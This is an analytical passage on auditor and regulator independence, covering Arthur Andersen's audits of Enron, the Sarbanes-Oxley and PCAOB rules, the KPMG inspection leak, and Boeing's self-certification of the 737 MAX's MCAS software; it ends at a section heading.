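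The scheme worked as long as Enron's share price held up. In late 2000, the share price and the value of the investments both fell, and two of the Raptors could no longer pay. Enron's accountants, working with Andersen, got the company past the year-end by having all four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days. In March 2001 Enron put in more of its own stock, which cut the loss it had to report for the quarter from $504 million to $36.6 million. From the third quarter of 2000 through the third quarter of 2001, Enron reported pre-tax profits of $1.5 billion, before the charge for closing the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculated that without the Raptors the figure would have been $429 million.

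Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and advised on every stage, and the firm charged about $1.3 million in total for this work. The committee found "no question" that the accountants were in a position to understand all the Raptors' critical features.

Andersen's record of the 45-day guarantee is more damaging. The Houston audit team wrote in a memorandum dated December 28, 2000, that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. According to an amended version dated October 12, 2001, those partners had advised that the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. If the later version is accurate, the team received correct advice from its own firm and approved the accounts anyway.

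### What Andersen's partners knew

Andersen rated Enron a "Maximum" risk in its client reviews for both 1999 and 2000. Duncan and four other partners signed the 2000 review, which rated the pressure on Enron's managers "Very Significant" and gave "Form over substance transactions" as one reason.

Andersen told the audit committee some of this. At a meeting in London in February 1999, Duncan and his colleagues handed out a one-page table that rated Enron's main accounting issues as high risk. Duncan's own copy had a handwritten note that read, "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". The lawyer for another partner, Thomas Bauer, confirmed that the committee heard this message. Jaedicke did not remember hearing that the accounting pushed limits, and said that when the committee asked Andersen in private how it felt, Andersen usually said it was comfortable. Both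 sides had reasons to remember the meeting as they did. But even by its own account, Andersen told the committee that it approved of the risky practices and did not recommend any changes.

On February 5, 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email that one of them, Michael Jones, sent the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, how much he earned from LJM, whether the accounts disclosed enough about the deals, and whether Andersen understood their substance. They also discussed whether the size of the fees might make the firm look dependent on Enron. Jones wrote that fees could reach $100 million a year, which did not trouble the partners as long as the nature of the work was acceptable. They decided to keep Enron because Andersen "appeared" to have the right people and processes to manage the risk.

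A week later Duncan's team met the audit committee. Andersen said it had reviewed whether the disclosures about Fastow's partnerships were adequate and would approve the accounts without reservation. Powers and colleagues criticised the firm for keeping its partners' serious concerns from the committee, which could have acted on them. The directors told the Senate subcommittee that they had regularly given Andersen the chance to speak without managers in the room.

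The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work. Bass belonged to the Professional Standards Group, which advised Andersen's audit teams on hard accounting questions. Emails that a House committee released in 2002 show that he had objected to the accounting for several LJM deals, and that the audit team had overridden him or recorded him as agreeing. Bass complained to a superior that Enron seemed to know whatever Andersen's staff said to each other about its accounts. Berardino had visited Enron's headquarters shortly before the removal, though the timing does not prove that the visit led to it. The directors said they knew about neither event.

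As a second approver, Bass should have been useful because he did not work for Duncan and did not need to please Enron, but he stopped being useful once Enron could ask for someone else.

### The collapse and the shredding

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a third-quarter loss of $618 million, including a $544 million charge for ending its dealings with the Raptors. The same day its chairman, Kenneth Lay, told analysts that shareholders' equity, the value left to the owners after debts, would fall by $1.2 billion. Of this, $1 billion corrected the basic mistake of counting the Raptors' promises to pay later for Enron shares, and rights to shares, as new capital. Enron's accountants said that Andersen had approved the 2001 part of this treatment. Investors sold their shares, the credit-rating agencies downgraded Enron in November, and a rescue merger with its rival Dynegy fell through.

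Andersen had expected trouble, according to the trial evidence the Supreme Court summarised in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). On October 9, 2001, Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". On October 12 she suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's policy on keeping and discarding documents. Andersen learned on October 19 that the SEC had asked Enron for information, and on October 23 David Duncan, who led the Enron team, told its members to comply with the policy. Staff then destroyed large quantities of paper and computer files. They stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

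In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the firm itself with corruptly persuading employees to withhold documents from an official proceeding or alter them. Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction and testified for the government. The jury convicted Andersen on June 15, after ten days of deliberation. Several jurors told reporters that an email from Temple had influenced them more than the shredding. In it she advised Duncan to change a memorandum so that it no longer suggested Andersen had thought Enron's earnings announcement misleading.

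Clients had been leaving since the winter, and Andersen gave up auditing listed companies by the end of August. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had misinformed the jury about the law. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuaded others, which the Court held to mean a person conscious of doing wrong. The judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed its conduct was lawful, and had let them convict without linking the destruction of documents to any particular proceeding. The Court noted that companies commonly have policies for discarding documents, partly to keep them out of other people's hands, and that telling staff to follow one is not ordinarily wrongful.

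The Court's 2005 ruling sent the case back to the lower courts without finding Andersen innocent, and a second jury with correct instructions could still have convicted the firm. The government chose not to hold another trial, and Duncan withdrew his guilty plea. The Court did not rule on the quality of the audits or the auditors' independence, because neither was part of the charge. Neither the 2002 verdict nor the 2005 ruling is therefore evidence of whether Andersen approved false accounts.

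In 2008 Duncan settled the SEC's claim that he had recklessly approved Enron's accounts for 1998 to 2000. He neither admitted nor denied the claim.

### Andersen's defence

Andersen argued that Enron had withheld information. This is plausible for Chewco and may be true of some LJM asset sales. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that, in three of those sales, Enron employees had secretly promised to protect LJM against loss, which would have meant that these were not true sales. Andersen's argument fails for the Raptors, which it helped to build, and for Fastow's conflict of interest, which 14 Andersen partners had discussed.

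A second argument, which Berardino made in the Wall Street Journal in December 2001, was that the accounting rules were weak. He had a point. The rules let a company leave an entity off its books once outsiders had put up 3% of the money, which encouraged companies to find outsiders who would put up just that much. The test of who controlled an entity was subjective, and there was little official guidance.

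However, Chewco failed even the 3% test. The Raptors conflicted with an older and clearer principle, that a company may not normally report a rise in its own share price as profit. Berardino conceded that Andersen had been wrong about LJM1's first deal, a hedge on Enron's shares in the internet company Rhythms NetConnections. Correcting that error cut Enron's reported 1999 profit by $95 million. Weak rules also left more to the auditor's judgement. One of the firm's own lawyers told the Senate subcommittee that it would be "ridiculous" to call Enron's accounting mainstream.

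Andersen's supporters also saw the firm as a scapegoat. Its lawyers called the indictment an abuse of government power, and many people who lost their jobs had never worked on Enron. Neither investigation put the whole blame on Andersen. Powers and colleagues held management primarily responsible and also criticised the directors and Enron's outside lawyers. The Senate subcommittee found that the directors knew about much of what was wrong and let it continue. The scapegoat argument is persuasive about the punishment, which fell on the entire firm for a conviction that was later overturned, but it is much weaker about the audits, because other people's failures do not explain why Andersen approved accounts that its own partners distrusted.

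### Dependence or bad auditing

An incompetent auditor with no ties to Enron could have made some of these mistakes. Chewco is one, if Andersen really did not know about the collateral, and the $1 billion error in shareholders' equity is another. That error broke a basic rule, and there is no sign that anyone at Andersen noticed it before August 2001 or faced pressure to ignore it.

Bass's removal is the clearest evidence of dependence, because Enron asked for a change in who checked its accounts and Andersen agreed. A clash of personalities might explain why Enron wanted him gone, but not why Enron had a say. Andersen's silence towards the audit committee in February 2001 is nearly as clear a sign, because its partners had already found the problem and speaking up would have risked the goodwill of Enron's managers.

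Andersen became stricter about valuing restricted Enron shares after the trouble started, which also suggests that it depended on Enron. These shares could not be sold for several years, so they were worth less than ordinary ones. When Enron ended the Rhythms deal in 2000, it took back restricted shares at full value, which made the terms look fairer to Enron than they were. Andersen reviewed the transaction and apparently raised no objection. When Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001, Andersen insisted on the lower value, which reduced the Raptors' assets by about $350 million and so increased Enron's loss. By then Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had resigned, and Watkins had taken her fears to Lay and to a former colleague at Andersen. An auditor worried about exposure would have become stricter around then. But Andersen might also just have learned from the earlier case,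 so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

Other decisions are harder to classify. In September 2000 Enron transferred shares in a subsidiary, The New Power Company, to one of the Raptors at $10.75 each. Five days earlier it had told employees that New Power would probably go public at $18 to $20. Andersen agreed to the lower price because it came from the last sale. Using that price was defensible, and it also suited Enron. LJM2 took out $39.5 million about a week later, when the shares began trading.

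Andersen's decision to stay with Enron is puzzling in financial terms. Suppose that keeping quiet saved $100 million a year in fees, that exposure would destroy the firm, and that Enron's work was as profitable as the rest of Andersen's $9 billion in revenue. Silence then made sense only if the chance of exposure was below about 1%, yet Andersen had placed Enron in its highest risk category.

The partners probably did not think they were risking the firm. In 2001 Andersen paid $110 million to settle investors' claims over its audits of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, and $7 million to settle SEC charges over Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. If the partners expected losses of that size, they could have judged Enron worth the risk. Or they may have believed what Jones wrote, that the right people and processes were in place. His email fits either explanation, because partners who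 had talked themselves into keeping a valuable client would have written much the same thing.

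## The Sarbanes–Oxley rules on auditor independence

The US *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* became law on July 30, 2002, about six weeks after a jury convicted Arthur Andersen. It covers companies that file reports with the SEC, mostly those with publicly traded shares, and the accounting firms that audit them. Eight of its sections concern the relationship between these companies and their auditors.

| Section | Rule | Tie it weakens | Who enforces it |
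|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Auditors may not sell certain other services to an audit client | Pay; checking one's own work | SEC and PCAOB |
| 202 | The audit committee must approve all the auditor's work in advance | Pay | SEC and PCAOB |
| 203 | The two senior partners leave the audit after five years | Pay (the partner's own) | SEC and PCAOB |
| 204 | The auditor must report certain matters to the audit committee | None directly, but silence becomes a breach | SEC and PCAOB |
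| 206 | No audit if a top finance officer recently worked on it for the audit firm | Career and ownership | SEC and PCAOB |
| 301 | The audit committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Appointment and removal | Stock exchanges, by delisting |
| 303 | Company officers may not coerce or mislead the auditor | Control of information | SEC alone, in civil cases |
| 806 | Companies may not punish staff who report fraud | Career and ownership | The employee, through the Labor Department and the courts |

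An audit firm that breaks any of the first five rules may not lawfully issue a report on the client's accounts. This also harms the client, which needs a valid audit.

### Consulting for an audit client

Section 201 bars a firm from doing eight kinds of work for a company while auditing it: bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management or recruitment, investment banking or broking, and legal or expert services unrelated to the audit. The PCAOB can add to the list, and can exempt particular cases subject to SEC review.

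Andersen's internal audit work at Enron would be illegal under this section. Its advice on the Raptors is harder to classify, because the list of banned services does not include designing a client's transactions. Andersen might still fail the SEC's general test of independence, because it went on to audit the results of that advice.

The SEC's implementing rule, *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, relaxes five of the bans, including those on bookkeeping, valuations and internal audit. A firm may do such work if it is reasonable to conclude that its own auditors will not have to examine the results. The bans therefore mainly keep auditors from checking their own work. They do less to limit what a client pays its auditor, because the firm may still sell tax advice and anything else not on the list, and the Act sets no ceiling on total fees.

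Section 202 leaves that total to the audit committee, which must approve each service in advance but may delegate this to one or more independent members. The company must tell investors about the non-audit services the committee approves. Small jobs do not need prior approval if together they cost no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year, if the company did not recognise them as non-audit work at the outset, and if the committee approves them before the audit ends. For Enron in 2000, 5% would have been $2.6 million. But its committee would probably have approved far more, since most of its directors saw nothing wrong with Andersen's consulting.

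### Partners and their next jobs

Section 203 limits the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to five consecutive years on the same audit. According to SEC staff guidance that PwC (2003) reproduces, both must then stay away for five years, while other audit partners may serve seven years and must then stay away for two.

The hypothetical partner who expected ten more years of income from a client did better by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure was below 32%. If rotation leaves her at most five years, that threshold falls to 19%. With two years left it is about 9%, and in her last year it is zero. Her firm still hopes to keep the client for ten years, so its own threshold stays at 5%, and rotation does not stop it from wanting her or her successor to be lenient.

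Rotation would not have removed David Duncan in time either. He took over the Enron account in 1997, so 2001 would have been his fifth year as lead partner.

Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit for the firm within the year before the current audit began. The SEC extended this to anyone who oversees the company's financial reporting, but exempted people who had spent ten hours or less on the audit, unless they were the lead partner or the reviewer. It counts each audit as starting the day after the company files its previous annual report. If a company uses the calendar year and files on March 1, a departing auditor has to wait between about 10 and 22 months before taking one of these jobs, depending on when she last worked on the audit.

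The penalty falls on the audit firm, which loses the client, and on the client, which has to find another auditor, but not on the person who moved. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, a year's wait by itself reduces the value of a job offer by only about 7%. The wait may have a larger effect on trust, since nobody can safely write down a promise of a job in return for leniency, and the person who made it may have left by the end of the year.

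### The audit committee as employer

Section 301 makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and for settling disputes between the auditor and management. The company must pay whatever the committee decides the audit needs. Committee members must be directors, may not be affiliated with the company in any other way, and may not take consulting fees from it. Enron had been paying such fees to Lord Wakeham, who sat on its audit committee. Stock exchanges must give a company that breaks these rules a chance to comply, and must refuse to list it if it doesn't.

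Staying silent is profitable when p < qV/L, so lowering q would make it profitable in fewer cases. In the invented audit, reporting a fault lost the client with probability q = 0.6. If an independent committee cut that to 0.2, the firm's threshold for p would fall from 5% to about 1.7%, and the threshold for a partner with ten years ahead of her would fall from 32% to about 11%. The section helps only to the extent that the committee is less likely than managers to dismiss an auditor who brings bad news.

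Section 204 requires the auditor to tell the audit committee about the company's critical accounting policies, any alternative treatments discussed with managers (including their consequences and which treatment the auditor prefers), and other important written communications with management, such as a list of errors that the company left uncorrected. A firm in Andersen's position in February 2001 would have had to give the committee this information about the accounting for LJM and the Raptors. It would not have had to disclose the meeting at which 14 partners debated dropping the client, because section 204 does not cover a firm's internal doubts.

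### Coercion, deception and retaliation

Section 303 forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to "fraudulently influence, coerce, manipulate, or mislead" an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Only the SEC, not investors, can bring a civil case under it, and the SEC must show that the accused intended to make the accounts misleading. Someone who hid Chewco's collateral from Andersen to get false accounts approved would have broken the rule. Enron's request to remove Carl Bass is less clear, because a company can want an accountant removed for honest reasons.

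Section 806 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, covers reports to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. It binds both companies and their contractors, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also protects the contractors' employees.

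An employee who has lost her job has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not reached a final decision within another 180 days, she can take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, back pay with interest, and her legal costs. Her employer cannot make her sign these rights away or force her into private arbitration.

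These remedies restore what she lost, but they do not make speaking up worth more than silence. The supervisor in Tirole's model needed to be paid more for producing proof than for hiding it. Someone who expects years of litigation and then a return to colleagues she accused may still decide to say nothing.

### How the SEC judges independence

The SEC had its own rule on auditor independence before 2002 and rewrote it to carry out the Act. The rule's general standard is the reasonable-investor test, applied with the four guiding principles. The rule also lists specific prohibitions, but the SEC describes the list as incomplete, so an arrangement not on it can still fail the general standard.

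Many of the specific prohibitions apply regardless of the amount. Members of the audit team and their immediate families may not own a single share in the client. A member who inherits shares must sell them within 30 days of knowing about them and having the right to sell. If the client is a bank, a member may not owe it more than $10,000 on credit cards and similar consumer loans. An audit firm may not go into business with a client, and none of its current professional staff may sit on the client's board.

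The main advantage of such limits is that they are easy to check. They are a poor guide to how strong a tie is, because a partner who may not keep a single inherited share in a client can still earn a large part of her income from that client's fees. The general standard is meant to cover strong ties of other kinds, but applying it requires judging what a reasonable investor would think. In doubtful cases, the SEC encourages companies and auditors to consult its Office of the Chief Accountant before entering into an arrangement.

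### The PCAOB's money, members and powers

Until 2002 the auditing profession largely supervised itself. That year Congress created the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation and gave the SEC control over it. The SEC appoints its five full-time members after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants, so accountants can never form a majority. Members serve at most two five-year terms and may receive nothing from an accounting firm except a fixed pension.

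The PCAOB gets nearly all its money from a compulsory fee that listed companies pay in proportion to their market value. If the budget were $300 million and all listed companies were worth $60 trillion, a company worth $60 billion would pay $300,000. Companies cannot withhold the fee after an unwelcome inspection or choose a cheaper inspector. Audit firms pay only enough to cover the cost of handling their registrations and annual reports. Fines go towards scholarships for accounting students, so imposing more fines brings the PCAOB no extra money.

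No firm may audit a listed company unless it registers with the PCAOB and agrees to provide documents and testimony on request. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine. The PCAOB's standards must require firms to keep working papers for at least seven years and to have a second partner approve each audit. That partner usually belongs to the same firm and so faces the same pressure from its leaders.

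The PCAOB can ban an accountant from public-company work or cancel a firm's registration. The Act originally capped fines per violation at $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm, or $750,000 and $15 million for deliberate, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct.

Much of the PCAOB's oversight happens out of public view. Disciplinary hearings are private unless the PCAOB finds good cause to open them and the parties agree. An appeal to the SEC suspends the penalty, which stays secret until the suspension ends. Inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. That gives the firm a strong reason to act, but investors and audit committees choose between firms without knowing which ones had serious problems last year.

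The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget, and can change or cancel its penalties. Originally the SEC could remove PCAOB members only for good cause, such as wilful abuse of authority. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection because it gave the president too little control over the members, and the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

### What Congress left alone

The audited company still pays its auditor and chooses it, through its directors. Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), the rotation rule covers only partners and staff because of heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. The Act did order a study of compulsory firm rotation. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, published it in 2003 and concluded that rotation might not be the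 most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the extra cost and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge.

Defenders of having companies pay their own auditors could also cite the SEC's argument from 2000 that some conflict of interest is tolerable. On this view, section 301 deals with the worst of the problem because independent directors act for the shareholders, who own the company and bear the cost of the audit.

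Critics reply that directors are not neutral. A director may suffer from an unfavourable report on accounts she has already endorsed. And people about to buy the shares rely on the audit as much as current shareholders do, but have no vote on who sits on the board. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted companies to hire auditors for a fixed term, with no power to dismiss them during it or rehire them afterwards. An auditor with such a contract has no future fees from the client to protect, so V in the formula is close to zero.

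The critics seem right that section 301 shifts the auditor's dependence to a safer place without ending it. James Doty, the PCAOB's chairman in 2011, and Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor, disagreed about whether ending it would be worthwhile. Doty, who was considering compulsory firm rotation, complained that inspectors were still finding "seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors. Hatfield, who with two colleagues had compared partner rotation with firm rotation, thought that requiring firms to rotate too would add little. The PCAOB later dropped the idea of compulsory firm rotation.

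### The leak to KPMG

PCAOB inspections depend on surprise, and KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, got advance notice of them. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG, told his supervisors there that he had taken confidential material, and revealed which of the firm's audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. It also alleges that Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, kept giving him confidential information until she joined KPMG too, and that Jeffrey Wada, a third PCAOB employee, then leaked inspection plans to Holder while he was trying to get a job at the firm.

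KPMG needed better inspection results because inspectors had found a high rate of deficiencies in its audits. Once its staff had the list for 2016, they reopened the working papers of audits that KPMG had already signed and revised them so that inspectors would find fewer faults. The SEC found that this substantially improved the firm's results that year.

In 2018 the SEC charged Wada and five KPMG officials. KPMG admitted the conduct the next year, according to an SEC enforcement official's statement in Accounting Today's *KPMG to pay $50M for cheating on PCAOB exams*. It paid $50 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant to assess its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The settlement also covered audit staff who had shared answers to internal training exams. PCAOB (2022) announced a censure and a $100,000 fine for Scott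 Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, for failing to supervise the people involved. The fine was the largest the PCAOB had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

Here the inspectors were tied to the firm by their careers. Section 206 restricts auditors who join their clients, but Congress wrote no equivalent for inspectors who join an audit firm. It only told the PCAOB to bar former staff from practising before the board for up to a year, which leaves them free to take the job. The leak also made KPMG's 2016 inspection results misleading, because they appeared to show better audits when the firm had only improved its paperwork.

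Leaks by three employees do not amount to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, which requires regulation to serve the industry consistently or repeatedly. The PCAOB kept finding faults at KPMG's competitors, and the three are not alleged to have leaked those firms' inspection plans.

### The PCAOB and the independence rules in late 2026

Only an Act of Congress can dissolve the PCAOB. The House of Representatives' 2025 budget bill would have closed it and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the clause broke the rules for budget bills, and the final law left it out.

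The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since changed it. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, resigned in July 2025, three months after Paul Atkins took over at the SEC, and Jim Logothetis now chairs the board. Kyle Hauptman, another new member, was sworn in at the SEC's offices in August 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman*). That month the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also revised its plans for new standards after inviting public comments on them for the first time (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

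On September 30, 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled for the PCAOB against two anonymous auditors who had challenged its power to discipline them. *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026) discusses the decision.

CAQ's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders* reports that Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, expects the PCAOB to finish amending its standard on audit firms' quality controls around the end of the year and then center its inspections on those controls. Hohl thinks this may be tougher on firms, and it could be, since one weak control can affect hundreds of audits. But inspectors who start from a firm's description of its controls also rely more on what the firm chooses to show them.

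The Act's independence sections remain in force, and SEC Chief Accountant Hohl denies that the SEC wants to weaken its own rules. In June 2026, he described a review prompted partly by private equity investment in accounting firms and the spread of AI in auditing, according to *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026). His staff are updating their published answers to common questions and will work with the PCAOB to review the independence standards it borrowed from the accounting profession when it began. He had been blunter about those standards a month earlier, saying "They don't need their own rules," according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

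Hohl also passed on a complaint from one company's chairman and a member of its audit committee, who said that independence restrictions left them no choice of auditor. Only a few firms can audit a large multinational, and a firm that does banned work for the company cannot audit it at the same time. Because of this shortage, a company cannot easily threaten to dismiss its auditor, but its audit committee cannot easily replace a lax one either.

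In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most of the listed companies that must now pay their auditor to test their internal controls over financial reporting, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). The proposal would raise one of the main size thresholds from $700 million to $2 billion, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final rules on the SEC's main company reforms in early 2027. Meanwhile, the SEC set up a specialist enforcement unit in August 2026 whose remit includes auditor independence. The unit has no new legal powers, but Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* (2026) predicts more investigations, because the SEC's accounting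 specialists had previously been scattered across its offices.

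## Boeing employees approving the 737 MAX for the FAA

The Sarbanes–Oxley rules would bar a company's employee from auditing it, but US aviation rules let a manufacturer's employees approve its work on the FAA's behalf under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this programme on March 8, 2017.

On October 29, 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board, for a total of 346 deaths. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. China, the European Union and Canada had already grounded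 the aircraft when the FAA did so three days after the second crash.

The most detailed inquiry into the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen interviews. They quote at length from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned and that reported in October 2019. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao, whose department includes the FAA, appointed a committee of aviation and safety experts, and the Department of Transportation (2020) published its findings. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), also investigated. The FAA or the department appointed two of these groups, and the House staff were writing for politicians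 who were considering new legislation. Because none of the reviewers was a complete outsider, the points on which they agree deserve the most weight.

### Why the FAA delegates

For more than 50 years, the FAA has relied on designees, people outside the agency who make findings for it, because its own staff is small and a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than outsiders do. Regulators in other countries do the same. The FAA intended Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) to delegate well-understood, low-risk items to companies and free its own engineers for anything safety-critical or new. But in 2018, according to FAA data, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

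Defenders of the system could cite the safety record of US airlines, but it is weak evidence about the MAX because both crashes involved foreign airlines. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told foreign regulators in May 2019 that 7 billion passengers had flown on 90 million US airline flights in ten years with one death. That record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, not just the people who approve designs. The House committee thought it had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

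### From appointed engineers to a company unit

Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers as its designees. Some worked for manufacturers and others were consultants who could work for any client. The FAA created ODA in 2005 and had it fully running in 2009. Most designees at large companies then gave up their individual status and joined a unit their company ran.

| | Engineer whom the FAA appointed | Authorized representative in Boeing's unit |
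|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who pays | The employer, or a consultant's clients | Boeing |
| Who supervises | An FAA contact, alongside any employer | Boeing |
| How concerns reach the FAA | Directly | Mostly through Boeing's managers and advisers |

Boeing paid its engineers under both systems, but ODA gave the company more control over their appointment and over the information that reached the FAA. ODA was partly meant to reduce the number of enquiries sent to the FAA's specialists. The international panel found that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and that this kept them from raising concerns freely.

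A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The personal designation, which only the regulator could grant, was a useful restraint on someone who had no other clients to lose.

The FAA still issues the type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, and remains responsible for it. It decides which certification plans to keep for its own engineers. These plans set out how the company will show that part of a design meets the rules. The FAA can also dismiss a designee who performs badly, but it seldom does. In one case under the older system, it had concerns about an engineer's work from 1997 but did not refuse to renew his designation until January 2001.

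Before the MAX flew, the FAA had found that employees in Boeing's unit who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle two civil cases and 11 other investigations, most of them about known faults that it had been slow to correct. The settlement barred the people in the unit's top two positions from advocating for the company, but the unit's lead administrator was still a Boeing vice-president.

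### Who watched Boeing's unit

The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, in Seattle, supervised about 1,500 representatives. The international panel counted 45 staff there, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That is about one FAA employee for every 33 representatives, or one engineer for every 63. The inspector general counted 42 staff, including 23 engineers.

If the 24 engineers had each worked 1,800 hours a year and done nothing but supervise, each representative would have received about 29 hours of supervision a year. The real figure must have been lower, because the engineers also did their own certification work. The office covered five Boeing aircraft families, with two technical staff assigned to each, and some of those staff were new engineers with limited experience.

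A small office can supervise a large unit if it checks the right things. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of ODA companies often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety problems, and that the agency had no adequate way to work out how many people it needed. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing its staff objected to a plan they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They wrote that it contradicted human nature to assume that a company with a large financial incentive would always make the right findings. The unions had an interest in preserving their members' jobs, but the MAX soon bore out their warning that audits after the fact would miss unsafe features.

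### MCAS and its redesign

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. AVweb's *Review Panel* explains that the engines produced a light nose-up force when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS offset this force by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, so that the aircraft handled like an older 737.

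Boeing's first design for MCAS, from 2012, was for high-speed flight and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, to meet FAA requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had countered it, so a single fault could make it push the nose down repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times.

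The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether this made MCAS vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

Engineers assessing the safety of MCAS had to estimate how bad a failure would be, which depended on how fast pilots would react. FAA guidance assumed four seconds, and Boeing judged that a pilot who took more than ten might face a catastrophe. In November 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents about MCAS without changing its assumption about reaction time. One pilot in one test is limited evidence of how pilots in general react, but he was a professional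 test pilot, and the version of MCAS he faced was less powerful than the one Boeing eventually installed.

After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS or analyse what single or multiple failures would do. It had never classed the system as safety-critical, a label that would have brought more FAA scrutiny. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told House staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He had relied on engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. After the first flight, Boeing gave him restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

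Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines promised at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS externally as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative concurred. In 2020 a Boeing lawyer told the House committee that staff at the meeting had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that the record of the meeting limited that name to internal use.

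### How much the FAA handed over

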